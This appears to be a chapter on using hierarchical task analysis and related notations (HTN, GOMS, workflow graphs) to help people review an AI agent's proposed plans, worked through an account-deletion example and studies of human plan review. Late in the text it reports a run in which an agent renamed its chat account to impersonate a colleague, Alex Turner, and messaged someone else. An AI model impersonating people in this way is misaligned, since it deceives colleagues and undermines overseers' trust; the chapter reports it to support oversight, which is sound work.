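In this hierarchical task network (HTN) version, selection is represented by two methods with different preconditions. The plan omits the step of looking for objections and activity because the planner starts from a description of the world that already specifies whether the account qualifies. *NormCode* (2025), which presents a language for AI plans that people can audit, describes HTN planning as working in fully symbolic domains with deterministic actions. An agent reading a mailbox can't rely on either condition, so the steps that gather information may be the ones a reviewer most needs to check.

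The standard form also omits the goal. A compound task such as settle(a) has a name and some methods, but no statement of what should be true afterwards. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2025), in *ChatHTN*, add one. Their planner decomposes tasks with its own methods and turns to ChatGPT only where it has no method that works. In their transport example, the planner knows how to take a package to the airport by truck but not how to get it onto a plane and across the country, so it asks ChatGPT for a sequence of actions. After each decomposition, whether its own or ChatGPT's, it inserts a "verifier task". For a compound task $t$ with intended effects $\mathit{eff}(t)$, the verifier $t^{ver}$ is an action with

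$$\mathit{pre}(t^{ver}) = \mathit{eff}(t), \qquad \mathit{eff}(t^{ver}) = \emptyset$$

The check changes nothing, and the planner can continue past it only if the task has had its intended effects. It closely resembles the final test in a TOTE unit. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues found that they needed the check even after their own methods, which were correct by themselves but could fail when ChatGPT's steps came between them.

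They tried the planner on one problem in each of three domains and removed different methods to see whether ChatGPT could fill the gap. The planner found a valid plan within five attempts in every solvable case they list, though one case took all five. When they made the problem unsolvable, the planner returned no plan, although ChatGPT still suggested steps. The guarantee covers only the effects that the planner's model predicts, not what happens in a real database.

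A formal notation also makes visible questions about timing that ordinary language hides. Oates (2026), in *But It Was True When I Checked*, examines when a method's precondition has to hold. In his example, a robot must ship an order through an open loading bay while a separate maintenance task closes the bay and later reopens it. Under one common reading, the robot may check that the bay is open, let maintenance close it, and then ship the order through the closed bay. A stricter reading requires the precondition to hold directly before the method's first action. A small formal version with five actions has 30 possible orderings. All 30 satisfy the common reading, but only 19 satisfy the stricter one.

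The case of the customer who places an order on the tenth day is like that of the loading bay, because the account was unused when the agent checked it. A reviewer who finds a condition in an agent's plan should therefore ask how much time can pass between the check and the action. Oates shows how to translate the stricter reading into standard HTN planning with a kind of lock, which prevents the plan's other actions from running between the two. The lock would not help here, because the customer's login is not one of the planner's actions. Preventing the error would require either a fresh check immediately before each deletion or a database that blocks the deletion of active accounts.

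HTN planning can also show which parts of an order matter. In *Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy*, Togarepi, Quenard and colleagues (2026) start from a finished sequence of actions and remove the ordering constraints it does not need. One of their two procedures keeps action $a$ before action $b$ if the hierarchy requires it, if $a$ makes true something that $b$ needs or makes false, or if $b$ makes false something that $a$ needs. Across 71 benchmark problems, this procedure removed about 10 percent of the constraints on average, ranging from none in one domain to about 28 percent in another.

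In the deletion task, this test would let the agent export the backup and draft the warning in either order. The backup must come before the deletion, which destroys the records that the export needs. The agent could technically warn the owners after deleting their accounts, by emailing the addresses on list A, but warning them first gives them time to object. Unless someone writes this order into a method or a precondition, a program that looks for needless constraints would correctly remove it.

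An HTN gives a reviewer conditions that a program can check and a precise account of order. But somebody has to write the methods and effects for every tool, and the result is only as good as that description. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione, 2026) adds that HTNs have no explicit constructs for events or errors, so the software has to handle them by replanning. An HTN therefore has no obvious place for a clause like "if a message bounces", which is ordinary in an HTA plan.

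### GOMS

GOMS comes from the study of how people use computers, and its letters stand for goals, operators, methods and selection rules. Operators are the basic actions, such as a keystroke or a glance. *A Guide to GOMS Model Usability* describes methods as series of operators that may call for subgoals, which makes them hierarchical. If several methods can accomplish a goal, selection rules choose one according to the context. For a clerk who settles the account by hand, an analyst might write:

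```
Goal: settle the account
   Goal: find out whether it qualifies
      open the customer's page
      read the date of the last login
      search the replies for the customer's name
   Selection rule: if there is an objection or a recent login,
                   use the Keep method; otherwise, the Delete method
   Keep method:    tick "Keep"
   Delete method:  click "Delete", type the account number,
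                   click "Confirm"
```

This has goals and conditions, as HTA does, but it describes how a skilled user works a particular screen. GOMS is a family of techniques. Gray, John and Atwood list several ways of writing such a model, including goal hierarchies, plain lists of operators and schedule charts. A variant called CPM-GOMS drops the restriction that actions follow one another in sequence, according to Michigan Tech's *Goals, Operators, Methods, Selection (GOMS)*. In the simplest variant, the keystroke-level model, the analyst adds up standard times for the keystrokes, pointer movements and moments of thought:

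$$T = t_1 + t_2 + \dots + t_n$$

Usability Body of Knowledge's *KLM-GOMS* explains that the total is a prediction for an expert who makes no errors. It therefore leaves out the errors a reviewer is looking for. University of Auckland's *Lecture 21 Cognitive models* says more generally that goal hierarchies of this kind model routine behaviour and predict imperfect use poorly. The standard times also come from human hands and eyes, so they don't apply to an agent that sends its arguments directly to a database.

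GOMS could still be useful for studying the reviewer's work. If the operators for checking and approving one account add up to nine seconds, 400 accounts take an hour without a pause. Designers of the approval screen should consider this before assuming that a reviewer will read every entry.

### Workflow graphs

A workflow graph consists of boxes for the steps and arrows that link them. The arrows may show which step comes next, which data pass from one step to another, or both. For the single account, a graph of the data could look like this:

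```
account → search replies → objection? ─┐

├→ either one? ─ yes → mark as kept
account → query logins   → activity?  ─┘              └ no  → delete → receipt
```

Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN), a standard that many companies use to describe their procedures, has elements for nearly everything in an HTA plan. Filippone and colleagues compare it with HTNs and two other notations used for robots. BPMN has one kind of gateway for parallel work and another for choices, three ways to write a loop, and events for messages, deadlines and errors. It has more than 200 elements, a lot to learn for someone who only wants to check an agent's work.

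The comparison also raises two questions about any selection, including one in an HTA plan: can two conditions hold at once, and what happens if none does? In BPMN, an exclusive gateway takes the first branch whose condition is true. If none is true, it takes the default branch, or raises an error if there is no default. In HTNs, whoever writes the methods must make sure that exactly one condition applies. A plan in ordinary English often leaves both questions unanswered. In the deletion task, for example, nobody has specified what to do with an account whose activity record fails to load.

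Data arrows would make it easy to see that call 7 uses the wrong list. In a graph of the whole task, an arrow would run from list A to the deletion, and no arrow would leave list B. That unused list is easier to notice than a single wrong letter in the eight lines, and the reader may not need to know much about customer accounts to spot it.

The graph does not show why any of this happens. It can connect the warning to the mailbox without showing that the warning was meant to inform the owners and give them a chance to object. According to Filippone and colleagues, BPMN has no native way to state what must be true before or after a step, though some researchers have added extensions for this. Like any drawing made from a trace or a proposed plan, a workflow graph also cannot show a step that nobody planned. For example, nothing in the graph marks the missing check for activity just before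 the deletion.

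## How far to break a task down

An analyst could break a task down almost without end. "Delete the accounts" divides into choosing a list, connecting to the database, sending a command and reading the reply, and each of these can be divided again, down to single characters. HTA therefore needs a stopping rule, a criterion for deciding when an operation is detailed enough. The operations that the analyst does not divide further are called bottom-level operations. If the analyst stops too early, a larger step may hide the one that can fail, but too much detail leaves the reviewer with hundreds of boxes to read.

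### The P × C rule

The usual stopping rule in HTA, which Annett and Duncan introduced in 1967, weighs how likely a failure is against how much it would cost. The analyst estimates the probability $p$ that an operation will fail and the cost $c$ to the system if it does, and stops when

$$p \times c \leq T$$

where $T$ is the highest value that the people responsible for the task will accept. Suppose the company in the deletion example sets $T$ at 50, in whatever currency it counts its losses. With invented estimates, two of the operations come out like this:

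| Operation | p | c | p × c | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the warning | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | Stop |
| Delete the accounts | 0.02 | 50,000 | 1,000 | Go on |

The agent is more likely to get the draft wrong, but the deletion deserves the analyst's time. For Annett, the rule's main benefit is that it minimizes the analyst's work and directs attention to the parts of the task that matter most. He accepts that $p$ and $c$ will often be estimates. Rough estimates are good enough when the product is far from the threshold. Even if the agent got half its drafts wrong, the product would be only 50, while the deletion could fail no more than once in a thousand runs to pass.

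Deciding what the cost includes can be harder. An analyst who sets the cost of a bad draft at 100 is assuming that somebody will read it and have it rewritten. If nobody reads the warning before the agent sends it, and it gives the wrong deadline, customers may lose accounts they wanted to keep. With a cost of 10,000, the product of probability and cost is 500, and the analyst has to look at how the agent drafts the warning after all.

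Breaking the deletion down helps the analyst find where the 2 percent comes from, but does not in itself make the deletion safer. Annett says the obvious reason to stop is that the analyst has found the source of error and can propose a remedy. If most of the risk lies in passing the wrong list to the deletion tool, the remedy may be to compare the lists first, and the analyst does not need to examine how the tool connects to the database.

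The rule began as a way to decide what to include in training. In *Human factors for engineers*, Ainsworth says that Annett and Duncan originally gave two separate grounds for stopping. An analyst could stop if somebody was very unlikely to need the action, or if an error in it would do the system little harm. Multiplying probability by loss can give a different answer. For example, the company may never need to restore accounts from the backup, so on the first ground an analyst could leave that action whole. But if the restoration failed when it was needed, the loss would be enormous, and a large enough loss keeps the product above the threshold.

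### Why the largest source of error comes first

Chapanis's argument that error variances add up gives a reason for spending effort unevenly. Take three components whose errors have standard deviations (the square roots of their variances) of 10, 3 and 2. If the errors are uncorrelated, the total is

$$\sqrt{10^2 + 3^2 + 2^2} = \sqrt{113} \approx 10.6$$

Halving the largest error reduces this to 6.2. Removing both of the smaller ones completely reduces it only to 10.0.

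Correlation weakens the argument. If every pair of errors has the same correlation $\rho$, the total variance gains an extra term:

$$\sigma_T^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 + 2\rho \sum_{i<j} \sigma_i \sigma_j$$

| Correlation | Total at the start | Largest error halved | Both smaller errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.6 | 6.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 13.0 | 8.3 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Halving the largest error is still clearly better at a correlation of 0.5, but the two strategies are equally good when the errors are perfectly correlated.

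When one model carries out every step, its errors are likely to be correlated. If the agent takes "unused" to mean "no recent login", the same misunderstanding affects the query, the wording of the warning and the final deletion. Errors can also cause further errors. Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that models make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier mistakes, and that performance improved when the model could see only its most recent turns. The deletion agent could not be limited to recent turns, because it has to remember who objected two weeks ago. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a similar effect in seven open-weight models answering multiple-choice questions. When the conversation already contained a wrong answer, more than 75 percent of the models' wrong choices repeated it.

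The effect may be weaker in newer agents. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), Sinha and colleagues found that it disappeared when the models reasoned at length before answering, as many agents now do. Longer reasoning would not help with a misunderstanding that was there from the start.

Correlation also makes it easy to miscount the sources of error. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) used language models to classify every mistake in a set of failed runs as either a fresh error or a consequence of an earlier one. The largest group was mistakes in actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, and only 35 percent of these were fresh. An analyst who gave each of these mistakes its own probability would spend most of the effort on consequences of earlier errors.

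The P × C rule itself works even when errors are correlated, because expected costs still add up, provided that the analyst does not count the same loss under two operations. Two failures that each have a probability of 0.02 and a cost of 1,000 have a combined expected cost of 40, even if they always occur together.

### When every operation passes and the task fails

The rule has a different weakness, which is that it examines one operation at a time. Suppose a task has forty operations, each of which fails 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure is

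$$1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 0.33$$

If any single failure costs 4,000, each operation scores 40, so the analyst can stop breaking them down. But the task as a whole scores about 1,300 (0.33 × 4,000), which is 26 times the threshold.

An analyst can pass the test just by dividing the task into smaller operations. The deletion scores 1,000 as one operation. If it is split into 25 operations that each fail with a probability of 0.0008, each scores only 40, although nothing about the deletion has changed. One way to prevent this is to apply the threshold to the whole task and divide it equally among the operations. With forty operations, each would be allowed a score of 1.25, so an operation with a cost of 4,000 could fail no more than once in 3,200 runs.

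The calculation assumes that failures are independent, and it underestimated success on long chains of subtasks when Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested it in *APIFlow-Bench*. They had 19 models carry out subtasks in simulated web services, first one at a time and then in chains of up to 20. From the success rates on single subtasks, they calculated how often each chain should succeed if failures were independent. The prediction was almost exact for chains of two, but for chains of 20 it was 41.4 percent, while the models succeeded in 74.4 percent of runs. This result contrasts with the common view, which *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) states, that even small error rates compound until agents fail almost systematically on long tasks.

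Part of the gap comes from the grading, which did not check every intermediate step of a chain. Wan and colleagues also suggest that a model that handles the early part of a service tends to handle the rest, so failures cluster in some runs rather than spreading evenly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, calls independent compounding a useful null model, not a confirmed law. It interprets the evidence as showing that runs tend to go either well or badly off course, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which. A reviewer can therefore use the 33 percent figure as a warning that forty acceptable steps may not make an acceptable task, but not as a forecast.

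Recovery also means that a failed step need not lead to a failed task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simple model. At each step, a run without an error has a 3 percent chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5 percent chance of failing permanently and some chance of recovering. After 100 steps, about 10 percent of runs have avoided permanent failure if the agent cannot recover, compared with about 60 percent if it has a 25 percent chance per step of correcting the error. The numbers are invented, like those in the deletion example, but the effect of recovery suggests that $p$ should be the probability that the agent finishes an operation with the goal unmet, not the probability that its first attempt goes wrong, because an operation in HTA includes its own feedback.

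Agents often fail to use that feedback. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that in 72 percent of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88 percent of those cases, no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and a sample of failed runs cannot show how often agents catch their mistakes and succeed. Still, an analyst should not lower $p$ just because a tool returns a result that would reveal the error.

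### Where the probabilities come from

For human operators, Annett recommends drawing on performance records, reports of past incidents, interviews with experts and, for new designs, "what if" questions to the designer. According to French, of Manchester Business School, human reliability analysis began in the 1960s by treating the operator like any other component that could fail and giving each type of error a probability.

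Agents are easier to test in this way, because an experimenter can run the same task hundreds of times on a copy of the database. Wan and colleagues gave each model five attempts at every task. Depending on the model, at least one attempt succeeded on 85 to 92 percent of the tasks, but all five succeeded on only 42 to 86 percent. The second figure is the better guide for an agent with access to a live database, because the agent may not get another attempt.

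Even so, very low failure rates are difficult to establish. If an agent completes $n$ independent runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is about $3/n$. To show that the deletion fails no more than once in a thousand runs, the company would need about 3,000 test runs without a failure. Each new model or change to the agent's instructions could make the old results unreliable.

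An average success rate can also mislead if it comes from tasks unlike the one under review. In Wan and colleagues' tests, success rates ranged from 76 percent where the agent had to choose among look-alikes to 91 percent where it had to carry information from one call to the next. Most of the failures in the long chains came from two of the simulated services. In the deletion task, the agent has to tell list A from list B, so its general success rate with databases may be too high an estimate of $p$.

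### What makes a failure costly

The cost depends above all on whether anyone can undo the action. Wang and colleagues contrast resetting a test database with sending a message, which can't be undone. In 35 of their 95 failed runs, returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough. In the deletion task, a working backup might cut the cost of a wrong deletion from 50,000 to 2,000, which would reduce the product to 40. The company would have to try restoring an account before relying on that figure.

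If the confirmation of a successful action gets lost, the agent may conclude that the action failed and repeat it. Wang and colleagues cite one benchmark in which this kind of retry duplicated the effects in 53 percent of trials. A duplicate warning would only mildly annoy a customer, but a duplicate payment would have to be refunded. The analyst therefore has to ask what happens if an operation runs twice, as well as what happens if it fails.

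The maximum loss depends on how much the agent can access. The 50,000 could be the loss of 400 active accounts worth 125 each. But if the agent's password lets it delete any of the company's 20,000 accounts, a badly written command could cost 2.5 million. Even at a probability of one in ten thousand, multiplying the two gives a score of 250. The plan would look the same in both cases, so the reviewer needs to know the agent's permissions as well as its steps.

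The company could limit the loss by restricting those permissions, or by deleting ten accounts at a time and checking each batch before starting the next. If the agent has the wrong list, checking the first batch may reveal the mistake, and the loss would be 1,250 instead of 50,000. Using batches without checks would not limit the loss, because the agent would work through all forty.

### Other stopping rules

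Some analysts use a different rule, and many state none. Large organisations such as the military often use a fixed number of levels, for example job, task and subtask. This rule is easy to apply, and a program could enforce it. Annett objects that it produces too much detail in some places and too little in others. With three levels everywhere, posting the summary would get as much analysis as deleting the accounts.

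Another option is to stop at the level of equipment. When the analysis is part of a new design, Annett says it may be best to stop before referring to any particular device, so that the designer is free to choose one. "Find out whether the owner objects" would remain valid if the company replaced email with a web form. A reviewer of an actual run has to go further down, because the wrong list in call 7 appears only in the arguments to a particular tool. For existing equipment, Ainsworth mentions the rule of continuing until the analyst can identify the main interfaces or the functional elements within them.

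Annett's most general rule is to stop when the analysis contains all the information its purpose requires. In a study of air traffic control, the aim was to decide what to automate, so the analyst stopped at tasks that controllers could easily recognise and judge as especially demanding or satisfying. A manager who must approve or reject the deletion agent's run may need only the criteria for deletion and the arrangements for objections. A developer who wants to know why the agent chose list A needs every step in which the agent handled the lists.

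These rules can be combined. Ainsworth lets an analyst stop at a fairly arbitrary level and return later to any operation that needs more detail. A reviewer could start with two levels for the whole task, then use P × C to choose which parts to expand.

### Why a tool call is not always the bottom level

In a trace, the tool call looks like the natural place to stop, since it is the smallest thing the agent does that others can observe. But a call can contain a whole subtask. An agent with access to a command line could replace several of its eight steps with this:

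```
psql -c "DELETE FROM accounts
         WHERE last_login < now() - interval '2 years'"
```

This one call both chooses the accounts and deletes them, without producing a list that anyone could inspect in between. The condition also doesn't check for objections or paid subscriptions. The analyst should break the call down into at least two operations, because nearly all the risk lies in the choice of accounts.

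In practice, agents don't always make one call per subtask. In successful runs of Wan and colleagues' 20-part chains, the median number of calls was 14. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can instead add steps, turning a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

They also describe a run in which the number of calls is a misleading guide to where to look. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some software. Instead, it renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Of the run's 98 actions, only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent. An analyst using P × C would examine those two closely, but could treat all 81 turns of waiting as one bottom-level operation, as long as the HTA plan specifies when the agent should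 stop waiting and check whom it asked.

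## Rewriting a proposed plan as a task hierarchy

Annett describes HTA as a seven-step procedure that begins with the purpose of the analysis and ends with a test of its conclusions. It suits an analyst who can interview people several times and compare their answers with manuals and accident records, but someone reviewing an agent's proposed plan may have only a few minutes before the agent needs an answer. Annett lets analysts shorten or adapt the steps, though he thinks the reliability and validity of an HTA depend on the effort they put into it.

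### The seven steps before approval

The table applies the procedure to the deletion task.

| Annett's step | Before somebody approves the deletion run |
|---|---|
| 1. Decide the purpose | Approve the eight calls, change them or refuse them |
| 2. Agree on goals and measures with stakeholders | Ask the people affected which accounts must survive, and how anyone could check |
| 3. Choose the sources of information | Collect the request, the proposed plan, the tool descriptions and the agent's permissions |
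| 4. Draft the hierarchy | Break down the goal, then place the eight calls in it |
| 5. Recheck it with stakeholders | Show them the draft and correct it |
| 6. Identify the significant operations | Apply P × C, and mark whatever needs special knowledge |
| 7. Form and test hypotheses about failure | Try out the doubtful steps on a copy of the database |

To decide on the run, a reviewer needs to know what is missing from the eight calls, but not why the agent left it out.

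The second step may reveal that the people affected want incompatible things. For example, the legal department may say that some accounts are under legal hold, meaning that the company must preserve their records because of a lawsuit or an investigation. But the privacy officer may want old customer data deleted, including backups. According to Annett, an analyst can help people resolve such a conflict but should not impose a solution. An agent would be imposing a solution if it exported a full backup without asking.

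In the third step, the request provides the goal, and the proposed plan shows how the agent intends to reach it. The tool descriptions should explain whether "delete" erases a record or only hides it, and the permissions determine how much the agent could delete by mistake. Annett holds that an analysis is more likely to be valid if it draws on more independent sources. The agent wrote the plan from the request, so those two sources are not independent. If neither mentions legal holds, their agreement is not evidence that the plan can ignore them.

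Records of earlier runs can also help. But Annett warns that watching people at work may reveal little about uncommon events, which can be the critical ones. For example, if no customer objected in ten earlier runs, the records don't show how the agent handles an objection.

When stakeholders see the draft in step 5, they sometimes realise that something could happen that never has before. Users of agents also change their minds. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve people work with a web agent and found that their criteria for a correct result often changed during the task. In the deletion task, the privacy officer might agree to a 30-day backup after seeing the draft. The hierarchy would then need another operation to delete the backup.

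In step 6, Annett also has the analyst mark an operation as significant if it has special characteristics, such as a complex plan or a need for specialist knowledge, even if it passes the P × C test. Excluding accounts under legal hold is one such operation, because the agent may not have access to the list of holds or any way of knowing that one exists.

In the last step, the reviewer treats each suspected fault as a hypothesis and tests it. For example, a reviewer might suspect that the query looks only at logins and therefore counts paying subscribers as unused. The reviewer can check by running the query, which changes nothing, and looking for recent payments among the results. Annett calls such tests the only guarantee that an analysis is valid, and regrets that analysts rarely, if ever, report them. These tests should be much easier to run on a copy of a database than in a chemical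 plant. HTA has no list of error types or remedies, so the reviewer has to rely on experience or on an error-prediction method that builds on HTA.

### The deletion task as a hierarchy

The hierarchy below breaks down the goal that the stakeholders agreed on. The right side shows the call in the agent's proposed plan that would carry out each bottom-level operation.

```
0  Remove the unused accounts, keeping every account that must be kept
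   Plan 0: 1 > 2 > 3 > 4 > 5

   1  Establish which accounts may go
      Plan 1: 1 > 2
      1.1  Find the accounts unused for two years ........ call 1
      1.2  Exclude the accounts under legal hold ......... no call

   2  Let the owners object
      Plan 2: 1 > 2. Then, every day for 14 days, 3 > 4.
      2.1  Draft the warning ............................. call 3
      2.2  Send it to the owners ......................... call 4
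      2.3  Collect the replies ........................... call 5
      2.4  Update the list ............................... call 6

   3  Make the deletion reversible
      Plan 3: 1 > 2
      3.1  Export the accounts ........................... call 2
      3.2  Test restoring one ............................ no call

   4  Delete the accounts
      Plan 4: For each account, do 1. If it still qualifies, do 2.
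      4.1  Check again for activity, objections and holds  no call
      4.2  Delete the account ............................ call 7

   5  Confirm and report
      Plan 5: 1 > 2
      5.1  Check that only the right accounts are gone ... no call
      5.2  Report the result ............................. call 8
```

All of the agent's calls fit into the hierarchy, which also contains four operations that no call carries out. These four operations are checks or depend on one. The checks are whether an account is under legal hold, whether the backup works, whether an account still qualifies and whether the deletion had the intended result. The agent's list covers nearly all the work that produces something, such as a file, an email or a smaller database, but leaves out most of the work that would reveal a mistake.

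When an operation has no matching call, the reviewer should ask why, as the reason may be harmless. The database may block the deletion of accounts under legal hold, in which case this should be in the tool description. The agent may also intend to filter out those accounts within call 1, although the line reads only "query the unused accounts". If neither is true, the reviewer can send the plan back and ask for the missing step.

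The numbers on the right also show that call 2 is out of order. The agent exports its backup on day 1, before it warns anyone, whereas in the hierarchy the export follows the two weeks for objections. This order can lose data, though it looked harmless in an earlier section because the export still comes before the deletion. A backup from day 1 lacks whatever changes by day 14. If a customer corrects a delivery address in between and the agent then deletes the account by mistake, the company can restore only the old address.

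Operation 3.2, "Export list A as a backup", leaves the same call unclear in another way. The wording could mean exporting the accounts' full records or only their names and numbers, which would not be enough to restore an account. A reviewer might miss the ambiguity, but trying to restore one account would immediately show which was exported.

A call can have a place in the hierarchy and still be wrong. Call 7 belongs under operation 4.2 but uses the wrong list, and finding that kind of error takes a separate check of each operation. The call also deletes all the accounts at once, so even an agent that performed operation 4.1 could do so only once for the whole list, while the hierarchy requires a check before each deletion.

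Plan 0 is a fixed sequence because each step uses the result of the one before. This is enough for a normal run, but the plan still needs a rule for stopping if the query returns half the customer base.

### Why the hierarchy starts from the request

Sorting the agent's eight calls under headings would be quicker, but the resulting hierarchy would have no place for legal holds or for a second check of activity. Calls 1 and 2 could go under "prepare", calls 3 to 6 under "warn the owners", call 7 under "delete" and call 8 under "report". This would produce a tidy diagram that looks like an HTA, with a call for every box.

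HTA tests completeness by checking whether the goal holds whenever all the subgoals hold. This test can reveal an omission only if the goal comes from a source other than the plan's steps. If the reviewer has worked out the goal from the steps, it becomes something like "carry out the account clean-up", which the steps satisfy automatically.

The request isn't sufficient either, because the user said nothing about legal holds. The hold came up because somebody asked which accounts must be kept. Starting from the request still helps, because a reader thinking about the goal is more likely to ask that question than one who is only checking whether each step in a list is reasonable.

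Some evidence suggests that people judge agents by whether their steps look reasonable. In the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who accepted a wrong answer from the web agent often explained that it had followed a reasonable process. In one study, twelve people checked finished tasks using different summaries. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a summary built around the task's specification.

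The researchers then built an interface that listed the requirements of the task and the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people found errors faster with it than with the existing display. The difference was 0.65 on Hedges' *g*, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. But their accuracy hardly improved (0.18), and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). The samples were small and the tasks were questions whose answers could be looked up, so the figures are only a rough guide to reviewing plans. They do suggest that a clear list of requirements can reassure reviewers without improving the review.

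A reviewer who works only from the request will leave things out too, and the agent may have noticed a limit in a tool description that the reviewer has never read. Suppose the proposed plan had a ninth call that divided the emails into batches because the mail tool sends at most 500 a day. This call would have no place in the hierarchy above, but the reviewer would be wrong to strike it out. The reviewer should therefore finish the draft before studying the agent's list, then check each for things missing from the other.

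### How well people review plans now

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how people handle an agent's plans without any such method. The researchers recruited 347 people online and analysed the results of 248. Each participant worked through six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, booking a flight and setting an alarm. An agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model, wrote a numbered plan for each task and turned every main step into one action. Depending on the group, participants could edit the plan, step in while the agent carried it out, do both or do neither.

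Three of the tasks had good plans and the other three had flawed ones. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct result. In the groups that couldn't edit the plans, 81 to 97 percent trusted the good plans and 79 to 97 percent trusted the flawed ones, so these participants apparently couldn't tell the two kinds apart.

This comparison is a little unfair to them, because a flawed plan could still work. The agent paid a credit card bill correctly in more than 70 percent of runs despite an imperfect plan, so trusting that plan was often justified. The currency task is a clearer example of misplaced trust. The user wanted to buy euros and then sell dollars, but the plan put both transactions into one step. The agent took only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction, and no run with the unedited plan succeeded. At least 80 percent of the people who saw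 that plan still trusted it.

These plans were already hierarchical, with up to three levels of numbered steps, and the task description appeared above them on the screen. Evidently neither the numbering nor the task description was enough to expose the problem. An HTA of the currency task would list buying euros and selling dollars as separate operations, and a reviewer who tried to assign a call to each would find only one call for both. Reviewers might still miss this, since most participants overlooked the problem even though a tutorial had told them that each main step should contain a single action.

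Letting people edit the plans did not solve the problem either. Of the 121 participants who could change the plans, 104 changed at least one. Their edits raised the success rate in the currency task from zero to between 10 and 13 percent. But the average quality of the plans over all six tasks fell slightly, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale, because people also changed plans that had nothing wrong with them. In the alarm task, where the original plan was perfect, the success rate fell from about 92 percent to about 79 percent.

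Participants deleted steps 394 times and added them 183 times. It may be easier to cut a step that looks superfluous than to think of one that is missing. Some participants hardly engaged with the plans, including one who wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Those who edited plans reported more mental demand and frustration, and less confidence in the plans, than those who didn't. A reviewer would probably find it harder still to build a whole hierarchy, and could spoil a good plan by insisting on operations it doesn't need.

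One easy alternative is to ask reviewers a question before they decide. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), with 214 people who used an AI system for writing tasks. The system produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some participants answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some considered how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both and some did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to participants' mental load, but participants thought the questions about changing a step were more helpful.

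In the deletion task, the reviewer can turn each operation without a call into a question about an assumption. If no call excludes the accounts under legal hold, the agent is acting as if there were none, and the reviewer can ask whether that is true. Reviewing customer accounts differs from reviewing a piece of writing, so the result may not carry over. If it does, a short list of questions drawn from the hierarchy might help a busy reviewer more than the whole diagram.

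### Actions below the subgoals

Approving a good plan does not ensure that the agent will carry it out correctly. In the experiment by He and colleagues, about a third of the runs with a top-quality plan still ended in a wrong result, mostly because the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. For a trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. No more than 6 percent of these runs succeeded without human intervention while the agent was working, compared with about 22 percent when people could step in.

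Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, measured the two levels separately. They took 104 tasks on live websites for which experts had marked the essential intermediate states, and used those states to prepare a reference list of subgoals for each task, about three on average. They then compared the models' proposed subgoals with the list, and tested how well the models could carry out the reference subgoals by clicking, typing and navigating.

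Their main model was gpt-5-nano, and they also tested claude-haiku-4.5 and gemini-flash-2.5. All three are small, cheap models, so their success rates are a poor guide to what the strongest agents of 2026 can do. Even with the reference subgoals to follow, gpt-5-nano completed only 36.4 percent of the tasks, claude-haiku-4.5 completed 29.2 percent, and gemini-flash-2.5 completed 17.3 percent. About a third of gpt-5-nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and about a third of the web addresses it tried to open directly did not exist. A reviewer who saw only the subgoals would have had no reason to expect these failures.

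In the comparison of subgoals, by contrast, only 4.2 percent of the reference subgoals were missing from the plans gpt-5-nano wrote in ordinary language. It more often split a subgoal into several (29.5 percent), and 29.4 percent of its own steps matched nothing in the reference. The low rate of omissions doesn't show that the plans include checks against harm, because the reference subgoals describe only what an agent must do to complete a task on a website. They don't include the demands of people other than the user, such as a legal department. All four of the missing operations in the deletion task serve to prevent or detect harm, and a plan can lack such checks even if it contains everything needed to finish the job.

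Some of the steps that did correspond to a subgoal were subtly wrong. In one task, the reference subgoal was to search for Audi cars made between 1992 and 2015. The model's step limited the results to "model years before 2015 (i.e., 2014 and earlier)", which has no lower limit and excludes 2015. The step looks sensible on its own, so a reviewer has to compare it with the request to notice these errors.

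When the model planned in PDDL, a formal language in which actions have explicit preconditions and effects, the share of steps that matched no reference subgoal fell from 29.4 to 15.4 percent. This gives some support to making agents state what each step should achieve, as HTA does, but PDDL also makes plans shorter, which could explain part of the drop. gpt-5-nano also scored the plans, and the researchers checked only a sample of its scores by hand.

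The experiment also raises a problem with approving plans in advance. When a subgoal failed, the model could revise its plan once. Revising clearly improved its success rate, but the new plans matched the reference less well. In the formal language, the share of missing subgoals rose from 2.2 to 14.5 percent, perhaps partly because the model had already completed some of them. If the deletion agent revised its plan on the tenth day, the reviewer would have approved a plan that the agent was no longer following. A hierarchy that starts from the request would still be valid because the goal has not changed, and the reviewer could place the new calls in it.

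### Who should write the hierarchy

The agent itself could write the hierarchy with very little effort. Oota and colleagues prompted an agent to do something similar when fixing software bugs. The agent lists its top-level subgoals in order of dependency and labels each one as either a single tool call or something to break down further, down to a maximum depth. This produces a hierarchy, but the breakdown stops at single tool calls, which may hide most of the risk. The agent is also told to write each subgoal as a short verb phrase, which leaves out what should be true afterwards.

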